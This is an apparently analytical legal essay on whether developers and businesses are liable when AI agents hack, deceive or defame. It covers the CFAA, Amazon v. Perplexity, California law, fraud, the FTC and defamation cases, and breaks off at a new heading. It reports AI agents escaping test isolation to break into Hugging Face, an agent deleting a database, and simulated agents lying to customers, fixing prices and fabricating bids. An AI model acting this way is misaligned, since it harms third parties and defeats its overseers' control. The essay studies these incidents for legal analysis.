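In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. Johnson (2026) writes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that a human who did the same things would almost certainly face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal hacking statute. The incident is close to a real example of what Abbott and Sarch call a Hard AI Crime, although OpenAI had more warning than the university in their hypothetical case.

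### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of the safeguards in its public products to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran the tests on computers that it had tried to isolate from the internet. The agents got past this isolation, inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test tasks, and went looking for them. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI called the break-in an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests.

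The agents combined flaws in Hugging Face's systems with login credentials its users had left exposed online. They reached some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents got into other companies' systems, including a Modal Labs customer's.

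The legal arguments depend heavily on what people at OpenAI knew and when. OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Some got around the block on internet access. In unrelated work, others used exposed Hugging Face credentials | An internal team saw the message board and some forbidden internet access |
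| 26–27 June | They took administrator control of an internal server | A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Their heavy activity knocked the server offline | Staff discovered the takeover, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the flaws they had found and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | They reached the internet by a new route and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
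| 19–21 July | | OpenAI detected suspicious activity, informed Hugging Face and disclosed the incident publicly |

The warnings did not all reach the same people. OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. It concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response.

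Johnson refers to hacks by models at Anthropic, Meta and Google as well as OpenAI, and by October described agents escaping their tests and hacking organisations as "seemingly routine". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of problematic behaviour by AI agents, though that figure is not a count of break-ins. Some incidents may stay private. According to KQED, California's new law on advanced AI did not oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack.

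### What the federal hacking law requires

The CFAA offence that fits best punishes whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. Almost any computer connected to the internet is protected. The agents obtained information, so the difficulty is in applying the quoted words.

In the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, "whoever" means a person, which the Act defines to include individuals, corporations, government bodies and any "legal or other entity". A prosecutor could try to argue that an AI agent is an "other entity", but would gain little by convicting software. "Whoever" does cover OpenAI, because it is a corporation.

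Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, accessing a computer means entering it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared the Act's test to a gate that is either up or down, meaning that a person is either allowed to enter or not. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He did not violate the Act, despite his improper reason, because he was entitled to use the database.

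Prosecutors could easily establish that the access was "without authorization", because Hugging Face had not invited anyone to log in with other people's credentials or exploit flaws in its systems. But the Justice Department's rules also require prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. According to OpenAI, none of its staff knew until a week after the break-in that its agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems.

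The main obstacle is the word "intentionally". The earliest version of the law used "knowingly", but Congress changed it to "intentionally" for this offence in 1986 to make clear that it did not mean to punish people who enter someone else's computer by mistake or through carelessness. When an agent breaks out of a test because its developer built a poor barrier, that looks like carelessness.

Other parts of the Act concern damage. One covers people who cause it recklessly, but only if they first "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization". It was written for an intruder who breaks into a hospital's network to read files and accidentally crashes the appointment system. A neighbouring offence requires no particular state of mind about the damage, but it also requires intentional access. Congress did not create an offence of reckless access, so showing that an AI agent's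 developer ignored a risk is not enough under either offence, although it is much easier than showing that the developer wanted a break-in.

Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they have to prove the same violation and usually at least $5,000 in losses. They can't sue under the Act for the negligent design or manufacture of software. To argue that OpenAI had built its agents or its test environment carelessly, Hugging Face would have to use another area of law, such as ordinary negligence.

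### Did anyone intend the access?

Prosecutors have won a conviction under the CFAA for software that went further than its creator meant it to. In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He wanted to expose weaknesses in network security and had designed the program to spread without drawing attention. It spread far faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that the prosecution had to prove he intended to access the computers, but not that he intended to damage them.

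Under *Morris*, a person can access a computer through a program that runs unsupervised, and it is no defence that the program did more harm than its author planned. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, so his intention to access them was clear. OpenAI wanted its agents to break into test targets it had set up. Its position resembles that of someone who fires at a target on a shooting range and hits a passer-by beyond the fence, having meant to fire the gun but not to hit anyone. If the passer-by died, the shooter could be guilty of manslaughter through recklessness, but the CFAA has no equivalent offence of reckless access.

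The main argument for liability is that ignorance stops being an excuse as incidents accumulate. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks only the first company to suffer such an incident can say it did not know its agents were capable of this. After a few incidents, he would treat the next one as done knowingly.

Kajunju's argument proves foreseeability more easily than knowledge. A carmaker that sells a million cars knows that some of them will kill people, but it does not intentionally run anyone over. Likewise, a developer that runs millions of tests may be sure that an agent will eventually escape, without knowing which agent, when, or whose computers it will enter. The argument is much stronger when a developer repeats a test under similar conditions. If the developer had watched its agents leave a particular test environment and enter outside systems on most runs, and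 then started another run without changing anything, the next break-in would be practically certain. A jury could reasonably find that the developer acted knowingly, and perhaps intentionally.

OpenAI's record before July falls in between. If a court pooled what different employees knew, the company knew by 7 July that agents had reached the internet without permission and had taken over an internal server. It restarted the tests anyway, and the agents got out again the next day. But its staff had investigated, revoked credentials and fixed the flaws they found. Investigating a problem and repairing it inadequately is not wilful blindness, though it may well be negligence.

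At a Senate hearing in the autumn of 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident, the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt."

Ohm's test shows that the agents clearly committed the outward acts. They looked for credentials, shared them and used them to get into systems that were closed to them, and their messages record much of this. But replacing the agents with employees also adds the missing element, a mind that can be guilty, and a corporation answers for its employees. If Ohm's readers instead replaced Morris's name in his indictment with "a program", the indictment would fail.

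Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, similarly finds that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may have to act. In early October, the lawyers and legislators in Johnson's article were still debating which law to use. Some wanted the Federal Trade Commission to treat such hacks as an unfair or deceptive business practice, which would not require proof of a criminal's state of mind.

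### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The leading case on AI agents and the CFAA concerns shopping with Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity that has an optional AI agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon, the browser on the user's computer loads Amazon's page, and the Assistant sends screenshots of it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, which the Assistant carries out in the browser. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

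Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025 about the Assistant using its store, tried to block the Assistant, and sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October. Comet was hard to block because it identified itself to websites as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon sued on 4 November under the CFAA and California's hacking law, alleging that the Assistant entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

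On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial. According to HaystackID, the order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that Chesney considered the question close.

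Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that brought together people's accounts on several social networks. Facebook users gave Power permission to use their accounts, but Facebook told the company to stop and blocked its internet addresses. Power got around the block. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power broke the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after being told to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the principle that Chesney extended to AI agents: a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if users consent to it.

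The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction within about a week, and on 4 August a unanimous panel overturned it. Judge Milan Smith's opinion addresses who entered Amazon's computers but not whether they had permission.

The panel rejected each theory that Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers. The company had not entered directly, because its servers had not communicated with Amazon's. The Assistant could not have entered on Perplexity's behalf, because the CFAA applies to persons, and the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity had not used that tool to enter either. The user had entered with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity's role in receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by itself amount to gaining entry.

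The panel cited a federal firearms statute's definition of "whoever" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). This probably makes no difference, since the general definition for federal statutes contains much the same list of individuals and organisations.

The panel also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA has the same meaning in civil and criminal cases, so a broad reading in Amazon's lawsuit would also have expanded criminal liability. The panel worried that ordinary users could be prosecuted for helping Perplexity gain access. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the panel distinguished *Power Ventures* as a case about authorisation in which the court had assumed that Power was the one gaining access.

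The claim under California law failed for the same reason. California defines access more broadly and also covers a person who causes it, but the panel thought the user was the one who caused it. The panel added that Amazon's evidence of harm was abstract and that an injunction would reduce consumer choice.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The lawsuit continues before Judge Chesney.

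The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on the evidence so far. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and that Perplexity might still be liable under other laws, including tort. They also noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the judges left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could itself be accessing a website.

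That last point could be bad for Perplexity's customers. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against them instead. They may have broken Amazon's terms without reading them. Breaking those terms is very different from hacking, and *Van Buren* makes a CFAA claim against someone shopping through their own account look weak, but an ordinary contract claim would not depend on the CFAA.

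The panel's focus on whose computer makes the connection has a drawback. If Perplexity ran the same browser on its own servers, it would face a much greater risk of liability, even though the user would type the same request, the same model would choose every click, and Amazon would lose just as much control over its store. Wilson Sonsini already advises operators of AI agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit. A developer can follow that advice without making its agent any safer. The test is clear, though, and it gives some weight to a user's ability to see and close a browser on their own machine.

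### When no user asked for the access

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning depends on the user having asked the Assistant to go to Amazon. That request established both who was entering and that the entry was deliberate, so the judges did not have to consider the two questions separately.

In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built the models, set their tasks and ran them on computers it controlled, without a request from any customer. The facts that helped Perplexity therefore count against OpenAI. If an AI agent is a tool and its actions belong to whoever uses it, then OpenAI was the user and accessed Hugging Face's computers.

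OpenAI's lawyers could reply that a person uses a tool to access a computer only when trying to enter it. On that view, Hugging Face was broken into but nobody accessed its computers, because the agents are not persons and OpenAI was trying to do something else. This reads too much into the word "access". A person who leans on a keyboard and opens a confidential file has accessed it by accident, and the Act excludes such accidents through the separate word "intentionally". But a prosecutor who won this argument would still have to prove that OpenAI intended the access, so the ruling in *Perplexity* removes one of OpenAI's defences and leaves the stronger one, lack of intent.

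Most business cases will fall between these two. The furniture maker's purchasing agent used an old password to enter a rival's trade portal. After *Perplexity*, the furniture maker, more than the agent's developer, looks like the one who accessed the portal, because it was using the agent. But its manager never asked for the rival's prices. A request to "find out what our rival pays for oak" would suggest a purpose without showing that the manager expected a break-in. The instruction "Log in with the password in this email" would show that the manager intended the agent to enter the portal.

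HaystackID observes that the user's device may hold part of the record of what the user asked for and what the agent did, while the AI provider holds the rest. A rival that sues only the furniture maker may need a subpoena to get the provider's logs, and the provider might have deleted them by then.

The rival may be able to sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act instead of the CFAA. A company can be liable under that Act if it acquires a trade secret and has "reason to know" that someone obtained it by improper means, which is partly an objective test. A manager who finds the rival's confidential price list in the agent's output has reason to wonder how it got there, even if they had no idea that the agent would log in to the portal. The Act also covers using or disclosing such a secret, so the manager cannot safely ignore the problem and start matching the rival's prices. The Act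 is less help to a victim whose intruder takes nothing secret and only disrupts its systems.

### A lawsuit under California's hacking law

On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST relies on this wording and also accuses OpenAI of taking data and introducing harmful code.

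The phrase "causes to be accessed" in California law fits AI agents better than any wording in the federal offence. LASST has to show only that OpenAI caused the entry into Hugging Face's computers, not that OpenAI entered them itself. The entry would not have happened if OpenAI had not decided to run the tests. In *Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit held that the user had caused the access, but here there was no separate user. California courts are also not bound by a federal court's reading of California law.

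LASST still has to prove knowledge. According to Lotz, its complaint alleges that the agents themselves "knowingly" entered Hugging Face, and that OpenAI's staff caused this with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. The first allegation will fail if the court follows the Ninth Circuit in treating AI agents as tools, because a tool cannot know anything. The second is based on decisions the staff made deliberately, such as disabling safeguards and giving agents tasks they could not solve in the intended way. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports a further allegation, that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were already out of control.

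Much therefore depends on what OpenAI had to know. If it only had to know that it was running agents without safeguards, and those agents then broke in somewhere, LASST has a good case. But a court would probably hesitate to adopt that reading, because it would reduce a crime that requires knowledge to something close to negligence, and people can be imprisoned under the same wording. If OpenAI had to know that its agents would enter someone else's computers, the warnings of May and June help LASST but may not be enough. The people who saw the warnings knew about forbidden internet access and a compromised internal server. LASST would need evidence that somebody also expected an attack on an outside company.

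LASST also cites California's ban on defending a case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The ban does not supply evidence of knowledge, because OpenAI can accept responsibility for what its agents did and still deny that anyone knew they would do it.

A more immediate question is whether LASST can sue. California's hacking law gives a civil claim to the owner or lessee of the computer or data, here Hugging Face and perhaps some of its customers. LASST has instead sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff base a claim on a business's violation of another law, but only if the plaintiff lost money or property as a result. LASST says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident.

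The California Supreme Court accepted an argument like this in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). A doctors' association had spent staff time helping its members deal with an insurer's policy, and the court held that this could count as a loss. But the work has to serve the organisation's existing mission and be separate from the lawsuit. For a group whose mission is legal advocacy on technology, it may be hard to separate the work of responding to the break-in from the work of preparing to sue over it.

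LASST is seeking an injunction, rather than damages, that would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers, or causing them to be accessed, without authorisation, and from engaging in unfair business practices. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz he hopes this would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI. An order limited to knowing access might change little, because OpenAI would presumably say it has never knowingly caused a break-in. An order against specific practices, such as running hacking tests with the safeguards off and a weak barrier to the internet, would have more effect, but a judge would then have to decide how an AI company should run its laboratory. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

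Hugging Face could avoid the standing problem by suing under the hacking law in its own name. In July, however, OpenAI (2026) announced that the two companies were partners in addressing the incident. California's attorney general could also bring an unfair-competition case without having lost any money, but would face the same argument about what OpenAI knew.

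## False statements: fraud, misrepresentation and defamation

Someone deceived by an AI agent has more legal options than someone whose computer it breaks into. Fraud requires a guilty state of mind, much as the CFAA does, but a customer can also bring several claims that require less.

Suppose the furniture maker puts a second AI agent on its website to answer questions and take orders. A shopper asks whether the oak in a dining table comes from a certified forest. It does not, but the agent replies that an independent forestry body has certified the oak and makes up a certificate number. The shopper pays $2,000 for the table, which is worth $1,400. Nobody at the company told the agent to say the oak was certified, and nobody there reads the conversation.

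### What fraud requires

The wording varies between American states, but common-law fraud usually has five elements:

| Element | The invented certificate |
|---|---|
| A false statement of a material fact | Present. The certificate does not exist, and it mattered to the shopper |
| Knowledge that the statement is false, or recklessness about its truth | No person had it |
| Intent that the listener rely on the statement | No person had it |
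| Justifiable reliance | Present. The shopper bought the table because of the answer |
| Loss | Present. The shopper overpaid by $600 |

Buyers generally don't have to investigate a seller's factual claims unless the claims are obviously false, and a certificate number looks genuine. This weakens any argument by the furniture maker that nobody should trust a chatbot. Reliance would be harder to prove if the shopper had sent an AI agent to do the buying.

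The leading case on knowledge in fraud is *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of an English tramway company told investors that it had the right to use steam power. They still needed the Board of Trade's consent, which they thought was a formality, but the Board refused it. The House of Lords held that the directors had not committed fraud, because they honestly believed what they said. Fraud requires a speaker who knows that the statement is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true.

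The second of these does not fit the furniture maker, even though nobody there believed that the table was certified. The House of Lords was describing dishonesty, and a person who has never heard of a statement is not being dishonest about it. The shopper has a better chance of proving that somebody did not care whether the statement was true. If the sales manager had seen the agent invent certificates for three other products and left it running because sales were good, a court could reasonably call that reckless. Recklessness is not enough for the CFAA offence or for receiving stolen goods, so in this respect fraud is easier to prove.

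### Can a company know what no employee knows?

The relevant facts may be spread across several employees. The workshop manager knows the table has no certificate, and the web developer knows customers ask the agent about certificates. A clerk who handled a complaint last month knows the agent invents product details. None of them is dishonest, so the shopper would want the court to combine what they know. Lawyers call a company's own knowledge or intent to deceive "corporate scienter."

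English law is reluctant to find fraud by combining one person's knowledge with another's statement. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent gave the buyer of a bungalow a misleadingly favourable account of it, unaware of its history of foundation repairs. The owner knew about the repairs, but the Court of Appeal refused to combine the owner's knowledge with the agent's statement. The trial judge had remarked that two innocent states of mind do not add up to a dishonest one. The position is different if an owner deliberately keeps an agent ignorant, so a company might be liable if it withheld its list of certificates from an AI agent in the hope of more attractive answers.

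American courts disagree about how to establish that a company had a guilty state of mind, and most of their rulings come from shareholder lawsuits. In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, looked for that state of mind in an individual official who made, ordered or approved the statement, or supplied information for it. The Seventh Circuit in Chicago was more flexible in *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008). It gave the example of General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Investors could infer, without naming an employee, that the company knew the truth, because well-informed officials must have approved such a dramatic announcement.

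The shopper loses under *Southland*, because no official had any part in the answer. *Tellabs* helps the shopper only a little, because its reasoning assumes that people check a company's announcements before they go out, and nobody checks what an AI agent tells one shopper. The inference would become plausible if the agent gave thousands of customers the same false answer for months, since somebody would probably have noticed.

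### Agents that deceive without instructions

As evidence about AI agents accumulates, companies will find it harder to claim that their agents' behavior surprised them. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes a study of how agents behave when nobody tells them to break rules or forbids it. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to test 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2. Each model had a simulated year to make as much money as it could from a vending machine, as in the simulation where Claude Opus 5.5 lied about soda prices. It also had to handle customers' complaints. Some agents worked alone, while others competed in groups of four and could email their rivals.

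The agents told customers that defects were normal product variation, and they invented company policies to avoid processing returns. Some also agreed on prices with competitors. Each agent paid $2 a day plus a fee for the text it processed, so longer reasoning cost money. Logs of their reasoning showed that agents that weighed refund requests carefully at first later dismissed most of them, often without review.

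An invented returns policy is legally similar to an invented certificate. Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the misconduct was deliberate and that the logs can sometimes be read as resembling mens rea. But the logs, like the purchasing agent's notes about the stolen oak, do not show what any manager thought. The agents also had no rule against lying, and a real business could easily add one, so the study is better evidence about careless deployment than about agents with sensible instructions.

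AI agents have also acted deceptively in other simulations. Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids in a later version of the vending-machine test, which it finished with a record average balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents in a bidding contest increasingly adopted deceptive strategies as they adjusted to competition, although nobody had prompted them to deceive. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) finds strategic deception in simulated bargaining and warns that it could also occur in real deployments where developers train agents to maximise financial returns.

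Some agents also appear to have tried to deceive real people. In a set of tests, Britain's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access and disabled their developers' cybersecurity filters. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute found 19 actions outside the intended scope, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. One sequence was the clearest case the institute had seen of an agent showing sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without being specifically told to.

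These results help the shopper prove carelessness more than fraud, because a sales manager who has read them knows that AI agents sometimes lie but not that this one is lying about oak.

### Claims that do not require dishonesty

A claim for negligent misrepresentation requires a false statement, made without reasonable care, on which someone justifiably relied and lost money. To show a lack of care, the shopper could point to any failure by the furniture maker to test the agent, give it accurate product data or stop it from answering questions about certificates. Many American states restrict the claim, for example to professional suppliers of information or to parties with a special relationship, so it might fail against an ordinary shop.

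A claim of negligent misrepresentation succeeded against an airline in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not grant the discount after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount, which Air Canada refused.

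Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", which it called "a remarkable submission". *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) attributes that argument to Air Canada, but the phrase was the tribunal's. The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

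*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision from British Columbia and binds no other court. Air Canada also offered little evidence about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not have to decide how much care is enough. A company that had tested its AI agent thoroughly could still argue that it had not been negligent.

That defence is weaker in England. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a business that signs a contract because of the other side's false statement can claim damages, unless the other side proves that it believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to do so. If a café had bought the table, the furniture maker would have to prove that it believed the statement. On a literal reading of the Act, it could not do so, because nobody there held that belief.

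The American shopper's easiest claim is breach of warranty. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, whose rules on sales of goods apply in every state except Louisiana, a seller's factual statement about the goods becomes an express warranty if it is part of the basis of the bargain. The seller need not use the word "warranty" or intend to give one, and is liable even if it took care. The shopper could recover the $600 difference in value between the table as described and the table as delivered.

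Under warranty law, the shopper must complain within a reasonable time and usually cannot get the punitive damages that fraud allows. A bigger danger is that a written contract presented as the whole agreement can prevent the shopper from relying on what the agent wrote in the chat.

### Consumer protection and the FTC

Few people will sue over $600, but a regulator can act for thousands of customers at once. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), deception means a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The invented certificate easily meets this test, and the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

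In July 2026, the FTC (2026) sought comments on a proposed policy statement about AI outputs. The agency reasons that AI companies could deceive consumers by distorting their systems' answers to serve undisclosed ideological aims, because consumers expect accuracy. The proposal concerns deliberate steering by developers, not agents that make up facts to close a sale, but the FTC also states in it that AI products are not exempt from Section 5 of the FTC Act.

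At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said of AI agents that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) interprets his remarks as an attack on companies that describe AI agents as if they were people to avoid liability. Ferguson also said that when companies had claimed a system was beyond human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed instructions. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that no rule, statute or court decision yet backs Ferguson's position.

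Ferguson's comparison works best when an agent did what someone told it to do. The record of the table sale would show an instruction to answer questions and sell furniture, and then a lie nobody asked for. Brinsa describes a real incident with the same difficulty. A coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, broke its written safety rules and deleted the company's main database in about nine seconds, using a credential it had found in an unrelated file. Brinsa responds that people had still given the agent its access. The FTC needs neither argument in the table case, because the furniture maker's own website misled a customer, whatever the agent's instructions were.

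The developer of the underlying model is harder to hold liable. In 2024 Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, opposed the agency's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. According to Brinsa, Ferguson held that the supplier of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. Holland & Knight (2026) describe a "dual approach" in which the agency has reduced enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about those abilities.

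The FTC has since taken more interest in what AI systems do. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan writes that the investigation reportedly covers safety controls on agents and incidents in which agents left their test environments.

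State of mind becomes relevant again when the FTC seeks money for consumers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not obtain refunds through the court procedure it had mostly used. If a company has broken no specific FTC rule, the main remaining route requires the FTC to prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This test is objective, but the furniture maker could argue that a reasonable person in its position would not have known about the conversation. The shopper cannot sue under the FTC Act. State consumer-protection laws often allow consumers to sue, but some require proof of knowledge or recklessness.

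### A false tip to the police

In autumn 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Making a false report is usually a crime only if the person knows it is false. The *Model Penal Code* makes it an offence to report a crime to the police knowing that it did not occur, or to knowingly give them false information in order to implicate someone else. The English offence of wasting police time by making a false report also requires knowledge.

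If nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip before it went out, these offences do not cover anyone there. Learning about it afterwards would not normally change this, because someone who finds a false report in a log has not made one. By contrast, a manager who discovers stolen oak in the warehouse and keeps it commits a crime.

The fallback claims, for breach of warranty and misleading advertising, do not help the police much either, because they bought nothing and are not consumers whom an advertisement misled. Stanciuc writes that the White House's Super Intelligence Force responded by telling AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, but this warning did not create an offence. False reports are a clear example of the problem the law professor Gabriel Weil described to Bloomberg, that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human while nobody was liable under current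 law.

An innocent person named in a tip like this might sue for defamation. Many states protect reports to the police from such claims unless the person who made the report acted with malice, so the question of state of mind would arise again.

### Defamation and the problem of fault

A defamatory statement is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation and reaches a third person. American law also requires fault. Private individuals must generally prove at least negligence, while public officials and public figures must prove actual malice. Actual malice means that the speaker knew the statement was false or published it despite serious doubts about its truth; it does not require spite. When a model has just generated a sentence, no human knows that it is false or has serious doubts about its truth.

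The leading American ruling on AI output is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Riehl soon found that this was untrue and did not publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

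The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, finding that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors and what he knew. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, and he could not prove actual malice because nobody at OpenAI had known of the statement. He also conceded that he had suffered no loss. Walters argued that releasing a system that makes up claims about people is careless in itself, but the judge rejected this because it would make developers liable however careful they were.

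Several of these reasons depended on unusual facts. Riehl was sceptical and well informed, and he told nobody who believed the story. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that sued Google in 2025, has made stronger allegations. It alleges that an AI summary in search results falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. If a court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company would not need to prove actual malice to recover its actual losses.

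In April 2025 the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta, alleging that its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol and kept making false claims after he complained. The case would have been a good test of whether a complaint gives a company the knowledge that actual malice requires, since whoever reads the complaint learns of a specific falsehood rather than just knowing that chatbots make mistakes. But Meta settled in August 2025, so no court decided the point. Starbuck sued Google that October over other alleged falsehoods, and in November Google asked the court to dismiss the case.

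The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario after an AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. The case was still under way in June 2026, according to Schneier. MacIsaac has an advantage over the American plaintiffs because Canadian common law does not require a defamation plaintiff to prove fault. The publisher must establish a defence, such as truth or responsible reporting on a matter of public interest.

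A German court took another approach in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users could check the information themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. Schneier reports that the court rejected both points and treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities." This made them Google's own statements, not material from other websites that Google helped people find. Under German law, a court can generally order someone to stop making an unlawful false statement even if no fault is proven, but damages require intent or negligence.

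Schneier supports this kind of liability, arguing that companies would otherwise have a reason to replace human writers with software that excuses them from blame. He also accepts that the ruling could be devastating for Google's summaries. With an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year, he calculates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second. That is probably too high, because not every search produces a summary. Most errors also do not defame anyone, but even a far smaller number of defamatory ones could be expensive if each led to a claim.

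A business that uses an AI agent to write to customers has less protection than OpenAI had in *Walters*. If the furniture maker's sales agent tells the shopper that a rival builds its tables from stolen oak, the message comes from a company that claims to know the timber trade, and it may carry no warning about AI errors. In an American court, the rival would still have to prove fault, but it could argue that the furniture maker was negligent in how it tested and supervised the agent, without showing that anyone knew about the message.

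## When the one deceived is a machine

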